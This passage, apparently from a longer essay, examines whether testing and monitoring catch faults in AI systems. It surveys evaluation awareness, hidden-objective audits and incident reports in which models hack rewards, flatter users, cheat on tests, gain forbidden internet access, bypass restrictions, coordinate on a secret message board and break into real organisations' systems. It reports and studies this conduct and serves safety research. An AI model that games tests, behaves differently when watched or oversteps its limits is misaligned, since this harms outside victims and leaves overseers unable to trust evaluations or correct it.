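A system can come to behave differently in tests without planning to. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. To avoid fast replicators, the experimenters measured how quickly the organisms copied themselves during certain episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others. Weeds that look like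 crops survive weeding for much the same reason. A developer who keeps retraining a model until it passes a fixed set of tests may similarly be selecting for good behaviour only in those tests, although she wants the model to behave well everywhere.

### When a system can choose how often to misbehave

Kovařík and colleagues also consider systems that adjust their behaviour to the tests. In their example, a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its software-writing AI wants to plant security holes. The company tests it 1,000 times and releases it only if it never plants one. Customers then use it 10,000 times.

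If a bad system planted holes at a fixed rate of 1%, a clean record would reduce the odds that the system was bad to less than 1 in 20,000. But a system that reasons about the tests would choose a lower rate. Suppose it can't tell tests from real use and gains nothing from honest work. It then picks the rate p that maximises the number of holes it can expect to plant,

10,000 × p × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

The system's best choice is a rate of 1 in 1,001, which gives it about a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. A pass therefore lowers the company's estimate of the probability that the system is bad only from 50% to about 27%. If the system passes, it plants about ten holes.

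If the company ran 10,000 tests instead, the system would reduce its rate of planting holes to about one in 10,000. It would still have a 37% chance of passing, so the company would be no surer of what it had built. But the extra tests would limit the harm to about one hole, because the system can't tell tests from real use and would have to behave well in both.

This protection disappears if the system always knows when it is in a test, because it then behaves perfectly until release and does whatever it wants afterwards. Kovařík and colleagues also consider systems that only occasionally see an unmistakable clue about whether they are in a test. If such clues are common in real use, for example a payment that clears at a real bank, the system can behave well until it sees one, and more tests are useless. If the clues appear mainly in tests, their absence suggests real use, so the system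 may misbehave when it sees none, and a sufficiently realistic test would catch it.

Even a perfectly realistic test fails if the testers don't recognise the fault. Kovařík and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that researchers trained to grasp an object by having people judge its attempts. The hand learned to look as though it was grasping the object. Training it on more judgements from the same people would presumably have made it look more convincing.

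### Danaher and sceptical theism

The usual reply to the safety test objection is that a faulty system could pass every test. John Danaher thought this reply might also support conclusions that we should reject. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) compares Bostrom's treacherous turn with an argument from the philosophy of religion.

Some philosophers argue that the amount of pointless suffering in the world is evidence against a perfectly good and all-powerful God. A well-known example is a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. They argue that because the suffering doesn't seem to serve any greater good, it probably doesn't. Sceptical theists reject this inference. They argue that people know only a few of the possible goods and evils, and that these may not be representative of the rest, so for all anyone can tell, the deer's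 suffering was necessary for some greater good.

Bostrom similarly argues that an AI's seemingly benevolent behaviour in tests doesn't show that it is benevolent. Danaher acknowledges that the cases differ, for instance because God would be infinitely powerful and an AI wouldn't. But in both, someone defends a belief about a superior intelligence by arguing that humans can't infer its real intentions from what they observe.

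Critics think this creates a serious problem for sceptical theists. Suppose one of them finds a child tied to a tree, bleeding and in agony. If apparently pointless suffering may serve a greater good, perhaps she shouldn't help. The critics want people to give up the theory because it makes the decision to help look difficult.

Believing in treacherous turns has less serious consequences, because it affects only what people believe about AI. But Bostrom also suggests that an AI might hide its abilities by deliberately failing the harder tests. Danaher asks how anyone could then be sure that an existing system hadn't already done this. His examples are Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM program that won a television quiz.

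Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this. The first is that Bostrom's idea leads to absurd beliefs and needs revision. Engineers constantly use tests to predict how their machines will behave, and they are usually right. David Hume pointed out that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, but everybody sensibly ignores this when making plans. If doubts about tested AI are of the same kind, developers should keep testing carefully and worry less about outlandish possibilities. He doesn't think this would show that AI is safe, only that this particular worry is misplaced.

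The other conclusion is that Bostrom isn't worried enough. Humans' sense of what is outlandish may be a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do. If such possibilities deserve to be taken seriously, people should stop all AI research and hope that no system has already taken a treacherous turn. The benefits of AI wouldn't justify the risk, because a system planning such a turn might provide them too. Danaher adds that the comparison with God makes this conclusion more persuasive, because a few tests in a sealed environment reveal much less about an AI than everything in the world would reveal about its creator.

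Danaher doesn't choose between the two. He thinks the debate needs a standard for how likely a scenario has to be before it counts.

### The con man

Yudkowsky answers Danaher with an analogy. On Wednesday, a stranger is supposed to give you a billion dollars, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. To reassure yourself, you spend Tuesday asking him for five-dollar bills, and he hands them over every time. A con man would do the same, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the test gives you almost no evidence that the stranger is honest.

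This answers the objection that fear of a treacherous turn leads to doubt about everything. You can still look into the stranger's past or ask a bank about him, and you have no reason to distrust your friends. A con man also has an obvious reason to be generous on Tuesday. Nobody has a comparably simple explanation of how malaria serves a greater good, which is why Yudkowsky thinks sceptical theism is the wrong comparison. In the example of the candidate systems, 2.2% doubt remains after testing, which may be too much for a very dangerous system but isn't a reason to distrust all evidence.

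This reply doesn't meet Danaher's demand for a standard, though. People know that con men exist and have some idea of how common they are, especially among strangers who offer a billion dollars. Nobody has a similar record of superintelligent AIs, so the 2% has to come from theory or from experiments on weaker systems. The story also assumes that the con man never makes a mistake on Tuesday. Real con men do, and even a small rate of mistakes makes a long series of tests informative.

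Hardly anyone fears such a deception from Watson, because people have good reasons to think it could never have planned one. Those reasons become harder to rely on as systems improve. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can show what a system is able to do but can't establish what it is unable to do. In one test, the language model GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain kind. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A developer who concluded from the first result that the model was bad at this would have been wrong, even though the model wasn't hiding its ability.

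### How well models recognise tests

Whether current models could behave like the con man depends partly on their *evaluation awareness*, which means their ability to tell, or their stated belief, that someone is testing them. Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts of language models at work, from 61 sources, and asked nine leading models whether each came from a test or from real use. The standard score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models using software tools to carry out tasks.

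Those figures come from a newer study, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests.

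These scores partly measure sensitivity to style. Li and colleagues found that the models they tested, regardless of developer, tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. They also asked the models directly whether a transcript came from a test. A model that can answer this question correctly may not think of it unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted. They assume that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

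If a model's ratings of tests and of real use follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.89 means it could still sort only about 81% of each correctly. A faulty system that misbehaved whenever it thought a situation was real would then misbehave in about one test in five. If its mistakes were independent, ten tests would have about an 88% chance of catching it. A more cautious system would wait for an unmistakable sign of real use before misbehaving, as in Kovařík and colleagues' model, and AUROC doesn't measure how often such signs appear.

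Models also mention, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues report that in some tests by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs. The rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated such a suspicion rose from 20% to 80% during its training. These figures are lower limits, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

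Developers now discuss the problem in system cards, the reports they publish on how they tested a new model. In June 2026, Anthropic described the rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and added that the model didn't always state this awareness. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported significantly higher rates of stated awareness than in earlier models.

A later card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, contains a more worrying measurement. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated tests and found that in 43% of the transcripts it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Its main criticism is that the card hardly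 discusses whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to adjust the other results.

### What models do when they suspect a test

Researchers have observed models deliberately hiding misconduct from the people assessing them, although mostly in artificial settings. The evidence is mixed on the simpler question of whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested.

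Another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), reports a small experiment with a task that offered an easy way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of its attempts, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

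If these rates held generally, the extra line would make a clean test much weaker evidence that a model is sound. Compare Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical sound model that never cheats. Without the line, Fable 5.2 behaves well 66% of the time, so ten clean attempts would multiply the odds in favour of a sound model by about 64. With the line, it behaves well 93% of the time, and ten clean attempts would only about double those odds. A tester who didn't realise that the model had recognised the test would be far too confident that it was sound.

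The experiment took only a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. On a separate set of tests designed to tempt it to cheat, the same model, Fable 5.2, cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 exploited a grading flaw in an ordinary programming task that peralice tried, and overall it seemed to take advantage of weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5.

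OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite pattern when they compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six behaved worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they stated that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

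This is probably because the models often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting planted malicious instructions. A model that thinks a warning is a trap has a good reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately, and that six models is a small sample.

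A tester therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave better under observation. She could make her tests more realistic, but this gets harder with each generation of models. OpenAI warns that models can recognise even simulations built from real conversations if the simulated software gives inconsistent responses. She could instead study behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but evidence of a serious fault may then come too late.

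### Looking inside the system

Yudkowsky thinks that evidence about a strategic AI has to come from something other than the short-term results of its behaviour. He suggests, among other things, keeping a permanent record of the AI's thoughts to capture its first intention to hide them. As Danaher recounts, Bostrom allows that there may be a moment when an AI has thought of deceiving people but hasn't yet concealed the thought, though he doubts it would last. After that, the AI might disguise its plans as some harmless internal process.

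Kovařík and colleagues share this concern about *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, but suggest that it may be harder to fool than an ordinary test. Internal evidence has already added to what models reveal in their answers. For example, Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5 knew it was overstepping when it acted recklessly for a user. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers found internal signals of a model's awareness that it was being tested, and changed its behaviour on safety tests by strengthening or weakening those signals. Tests would be much more informative if testers could reliably suppress this awareness, because a faulty system could no longer tell when it needed to behave well.

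Auditing games directly test whether such methods can expose a hidden goal. One group of researchers gives a model a secret fault, and other people try to find it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high reward by exploiting its graders, then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective. In another game that year, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify those that were underperforming on purpose.

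Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model as the investigator. They gave each model they tested one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, or writing reward programs that are open to wireheading. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in total, varying how they instilled the behaviour and how they trained the model not to confess it. The investigator talked to a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

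The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write varied text openings for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internal activity were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on models trained more thoroughly not to confess. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group to 22.2% on the hardest.

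Sometimes the right tool made a large difference. One model had a fault that depended on who was asking. It gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise but treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation. When it could prompt the model to write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the fault in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

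In other cases, the investigator had the evidence and misread it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing programs that just reproduced the expected answers. A tool found internal signals related to programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human engineer could make the same mistake, since such signals are hardly suspicious in a model that writes programs.

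In the example of the candidate systems, an audit can reduce the risk that remained after ordinary testing. Suppose the developer audits a candidate that has passed ten tests, and the audit has a 58% chance of exposing a hidden fault and never flags a sound system. A clean audit would reduce the chance of a fault from 2.2% to about 0.9%. If the audit had only a 22% chance of exposing a fault, a clean result would reduce it to about 1.7%. Repeating the same audit would help less than you would expect from these numbers, as with repeated tests in rooms without tape.

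The assumption that an audit never finds fault with a sound system is probably too optimistic. Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted fault, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would find fault with a model that had none. One of the tools, meant to make models more honest, often led them to report faults they didn't have. A developer auditing a real system would have no list of planted faults to check such a report against.

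Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that narrow training like theirs may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually. Real faults could therefore be harder to find than the ones they trained in. But their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and they expect further work on the tools to improve its results.

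## What developers have caught, and at what stage

An *AuditBench* investigator could have evidence of a fault and still misread it, and AI developers have sometimes done the same. Designers can catch goal manipulation only if someone looks at what a system does and recognises it as a fault. Since early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published fairly detailed accounts of faults in their own models, including what their staff had seen beforehand. Most of these faults fall short of goal manipulation, but the same people and procedures would have to catch it.

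### Three lost days of training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a fault the company caught early. In February 2026, while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed that the model had started to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies. Some of its training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that didn't. It had also learned to pile on disclaimers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a saved copy of the model that hadn't learned these habits, and changed the tasks that had taught them.

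This case strongly favors people who expect designers to catch faults early. The model's reward hacking was visible in plain text, and Anthropic could undo the damage by loading an older copy. But with the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic didn't detect a similar tendency until late in training. It has been building monitoring tools since then.

By spring 2026 those tools were falling behind because Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could check them. Each environment is a task with its own rules for awarding reward, and a model trains on a large collection of them. In April Anthropic froze all changes to the collection for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to tasks that didn't work. Some flawed environments also stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers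 dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms.

### A model that felt "slightly off"

OpenAI's testers came closer to recognising a fault in April 2025, shortly before the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before launching an update to GPT-4o. The standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who had spent time talking to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while,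 but none of its tests before launch measured it. Managers had to weigh the good results against the experts' vague unease, and they launched the update.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

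The good numbers from OpenAI's trial with users are less impressive because the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the trial included that same feedback among its measures. A model that had learned to earn approval would naturally do well on that measure. The experts had no such measure to rely on, which may be why they noticed something that did not show up in the numbers.

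OpenAI thinks several changes to the model together caused the problem by weakening the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. It has since called the launch the wrong decision. It was able to correct the mistake in a very widely used product within days because the previous version was still available and the new one did not resist being replaced.

### Eight weeks of signs

The warnings were much stronger before OpenAI's most serious incident, in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were working as agents, meaning they used software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit security flaws, and had meant to keep them off the internet.

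OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file, although the agents were supposed to work independently. On 26 May, an agent gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have. An internal team saw examples of both behaviours in late May.

On 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded an internal service, which broke down. OpenAI's security team opened an incident, repaired the service and, as a side effect, wiped the message board. The leaders responsible for this response didn't know the board existed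 or understand what communication between the agents might mean.

The tests started again, and the agents had a new message board by 8 July. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. A new alert at OpenAI on 19 July led to an investigation, and the next day the company connected its agents to the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

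OpenAI's staff therefore saw the behaviour about two weeks after it began, but nearly eight more weeks passed before the company stopped the tests. The agents did little to hide what they were doing, since they wrote about it on the message board and in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. One team saw the agents communicating in May and a different team handled the breakdown in July, but nobody connected these parts of the problem in time.

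A single alert is usually weak evidence, which makes it harder to blame the staff who let the test continue on 27 June. In an invented example, a monitor watches 10,000 test runs, of which ten are dangerous. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which makes about 100 false alarms, so only about one alert in twelve is real. Any monitor that looks for something rare has this problem. The alert of 27 June would have been much stronger evidence to someone who already knew about the sightings in May.

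Nobody noticed some of the signs in training at the time, either. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model, it found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common as the run went on, and that training had rewarded some of them. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained the original instead, submitted a copy and received a high reward.

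OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors during the investigation to better spot the kinds of behaviour that had occurred.

Outsiders can check only part of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the sightings in May and the decision on 27 June, which matter most for judging whether people recognised the fault. The public knows about those earlier events mainly because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

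### A fault that only long tasks brought out

OpenAI had a different problem with a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing tests hadn't captured, so there seems to have been little for earlier testers to recognise.

In one case, staff asked the model to work on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The model instead followed the competition's rules, which were to submit results on a public website. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions meant to prevent this. Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions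 that other systems had submitted to a problem, and worked around a security check that blocked it. It told the user in its comments that it was doing this.

This is close to what Yudkowsky calls "more options, more problems". The earlier models might also have submitted their results publicly if they had been persistent enough to find a way, so testing them did not reveal the weakness. But it appeared while few people had access to the model and OpenAI was monitoring its actions. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately, and then restored limited access.

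Even in this mild case, OpenAI couldn't undo all the effects. It closed the public submission quickly, but other competitors had already read it. Several later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The spread of a better training method hurt nobody, but some information that a model might publish would cause harm.

### What nobody read

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic started searching the records of its own security tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April.

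In all of these tests, the model had to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. In one incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

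Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published this account, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The public library's security system had removed the malicious package after about an hour, but nobody traced it to Claude as a result. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar observed that nothing in the company's response suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic found them within two days of starting to look, but it looked because another company had made a similar discovery.

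In August, while gathering records for METR to examine, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months, since January. These models hadn't concealed what they did, but nobody had read the transcripts that showed it.

Even after reading them, people had trouble recognising the fault. In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By the end of August it had changed its mind. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that allowed them to continue.

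The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Anthropic showed other copies of the same model the information that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, piece by piece and without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic also reran the incident from various points, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

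Anthropic then tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. One that blocks dangerous actions as they happen caught them reliably. Another that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Anthropic's staff had accepted much the same explanation in July. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are useful when that reasoning is honest, but they can fail even when the model isn't trying to mislead anyone, if it has reasoned its way to a false conclusion.

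Earlier tests had found milder versions of both faults, which Anthropic described in its system cards. For example, Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical, then made excuses for doing it in a simulated business. But Anthropic says its audits before release found no sign of anything this severe. It had never run a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within the exercise's proper limits.

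The Hugging Face break-in and all four Anthropic incidents happened during tests. These tests harmed outsiders, so they were not the closed environments that the safety test objection relies on, and finding a fault before release is much less reassuring if the system has already attacked someone. The harm occurred partly because both companies ran the tests without the safeguards that protect ordinary customers. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model used the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product.

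### Every model tried to cheat

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has looked for cheating more systematically. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's limits or forbidden by its rules. Another language model read the full record of each security test and flagged possible cases. Every model that AISI tested for this attempted to cheat at least some of the time, without being prompted to.

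More capable models weren't consistently more or less likely to cheat. AISI thinks this is because cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its model. The result is some evidence against the idea that cheating will fade, or must get worse, as models improve.

Anyone who relied on the models' own accounts would have missed much of the cheating. When AISI asked models what they had done, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their chains of thought also often contained nothing about the cheating. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warned that models were exploiting loopholes in tests more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

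In AISI's most striking case, AISI had made the task impossible by setting up the test wrongly. The model was so persistent that it tried to reach AISI's own testing systems from outside. This set off a security alert, but no information leaked.

Impossible or nearly impossible tasks come up repeatedly in these incidents. The test that OpenAI's agents were taking had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the Hugging Face break-in. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The threshold model of the household robot predicts the same pattern. Testers can therefore look for problems fairly easily by setting tasks that have no honest solution. Anthropic has now added such a task to its tests.

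### How long each fault lasted

The table compares these faults with an ordinary human error. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026.

| Fault | Where it surfaced | Who found it | How long it went unnoticed | Response |
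|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacks its rewards | Training | Anthropic | Until late in training | New monitoring tools |
| GPT-4o flatters users | After release | OpenAI, though some testers were uneasy before launch | About three days from the start of the rollout | Return to the previous version |
| Claude Mythos Preview hacks its rewards | Training | Anthropic | At most three days of training | Return to an earlier copy, changes to tasks |
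| OpenAI's long-running model oversteps its limits | Internal use | OpenAI | Not stated | Pause, new tests and monitors, limited access again |
| OpenAI's agents communicate without permission, then break into Hugging Face | Training, then internal tests | An OpenAI team in May, security staff in June and July | About two weeks to the first sighting, nearly eight more before the tests stopped | End of the tests, quarantine of the model |
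| Claude models attack real organisations | Tests before release | Anthropic, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest case found in July, seven for the January case | Pause in security tests, notice to victims, new monitors |
| Models cheat in AISI's tests | Outside tests | AISI | Not stated | Review of transcripts, tighter security |
| Anthropic's bioweapon filters don't run | Contractors' conversations | Anthropic disclosed it | About 11 months | Filters running from April 2026 |

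The ordinary error, a filter that wasn't running, lasted longest. The company took 11 months to fix it, even though a filter has no goals and can't conceal a fault. That makes it harder to blame the delays in the other cases on clever models. Much of the delay probably had the same causes as in any large organisation, where nobody checks a setting because everyone assumes it works.

This is partly good news for the optimists, because companies know how to fix such problems. They can read more transcripts and make sure that alerts reach someone with the authority to stop a test. But they would need to do this reliably for every system they build, and the two companies in the table are among those that have published the most about their efforts.

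### Which systems were after the score

Only some of these faults involve a system pursuing its reward or test score. The two Claude models that hacked their rewards in training clearly did, and much of the cheating AISI recorded was also aimed at passing a test. OpenAI's long-running model was probably doing the same when it looked for other systems' solutions. But in the training competition, that model followed one set of instructions and ignored another, and it had no obvious reason to expect a better score for publishing its results.

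OpenAI calls attempts to cheat a primary driver of the Hugging Face incident, but most of the agents already had the correct answer to their task. They had read about the public version of the test and believed the grader would also check whether they had found the answer in the intended way, so they kept looking for something that would satisfy it. OpenAI's own grader made no such check, so the agents broke into another company's systems for a score they already had. An engineer who watched only their scores would have seen no change.

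The Claude models that attacked real organisations are harder to classify. Each was trying to retrieve the flag, which was both its assigned task and the measure of success. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the exercise, and regards the fault as a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. An equally fair description is that the models cared too much about succeeding, and the transcripts don't show which is better.

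GPT-4o's sycophancy had a simpler cause. The designers changed the reward, and the model learned what the new reward favoured. In the terms used earlier, the goal was wrong from the start. The open internet connection in Anthropic's tests and the filters that didn't run were ordinary human errors. This spring Anthropic discovered that, through another such error, a fraction of its training runs had rewarded or penalised models for what they wrote in their chains of thought. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because a model might learn to hide its real reasoning, which could make other faults harder to notice later.

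As the companies describe them, none of these incidents involved a model changing the program that computed its reward. Models have done this in controlled experiments, and a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 flawed environments would do it in simulations. But the public record from real development consists of reward hacking, recklessness and human error. That record is good evidence of how well these companies notice faults in general, but weaker evidence of how well they would notice goal manipulation. Goal manipulation might be easier to see if the system stopped working, or harder if the system had a reason to hide the change.

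### Faults that are missing from the table

A more basic limitation is that the table includes only faults that somebody found, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all faults developers find. Even if every fault in the table had been caught within a day, there could be a hundred others that nobody has noticed. Statisticians call this a *selection problem*, because the way cases enter the record affects what it appears to show.

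Counting only the faults found so far also makes detection look faster than it is. If two new faults arise every month, and people find one after two months and the other after 24, every fault on record at the end of the first year will have taken two months to find, although the true average is 13. The January incident is a small example. When Anthropic reported its first three incidents in July, the longest delay it knew of was about three months. Finding the January incident a few weeks later raised that to seven.

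The table can also miss faults that developers caught early. When an engineer notices a broken training task and fixes it the same day, the company has little reason to publish a report. Anthropic's freeze led it to flag more than a tenth of its training environments, but none of them has its own row in the table. An attack on another company, by contrast, almost always becomes public once someone has traced it. Because the table is built from published reports, it may exaggerate the share of faults that developers catch late. We can't tell from the table alone whether this matters more than the omission of faults that nobody has found.

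After finding the January incident, Anthropic looked for cases it had missed by scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and one that missed a quarter would do so about 32% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, and it used Claude as the reviewer even though Claude's reasoning had already misled one monitor.

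AISI faces a similar difficulty. It calls its counts of cheating a lower limit because its monitor may miss some cases. To estimate how many, it tested the monitor on examples that people had already identified. But people are more likely to notice obvious cheating, so the monitor may do worse on less obvious cases. AISI also says that, to the best of its knowledge, its published results contain no undetected cheating, but an evaluator that had missed a case could honestly say the same.

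The record is enough to show that developers don't always catch serious faults before they cause harm, because they have discovered several too late. In some of these cases, people had evidence before the harm but failed to see how serious it was. Testers were uneasy about GPT-4o, several people at OpenAI had seen the company's agents misbehave, and Anthropic had described milder forms of recklessness in its system cards. OpenAI's long-running model is the clearest exception, because the company's tests hadn't captured its fault at all.

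The record can't show how developers would cope with a system that hid its faults well. The models in the table mostly left their actions in plain view. That may be because current models rarely hide things successfully, or because the ones that do aren't in the table. To estimate how much they miss, developers need to search for a known number of faults, as in *AuditBench*. A company could secretly plant 20 faulty transcripts among the thousands that its monitors and staff review each week. If they found only 12, the company would know that they were missing about two in five faults of that kind, but it would still have to guess about faults that nobody had thought to plant.

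## Whether a fault that is noticed stays fixed

In July 2026, OpenAI made a repair that wiped its agents' message board but didn't address whatever had led them to set it up, and within days they had another. Even when designers notice and diagnose a fault, their correction has to remove the cause and keep working as the system becomes more capable.

### Causes and symptoms

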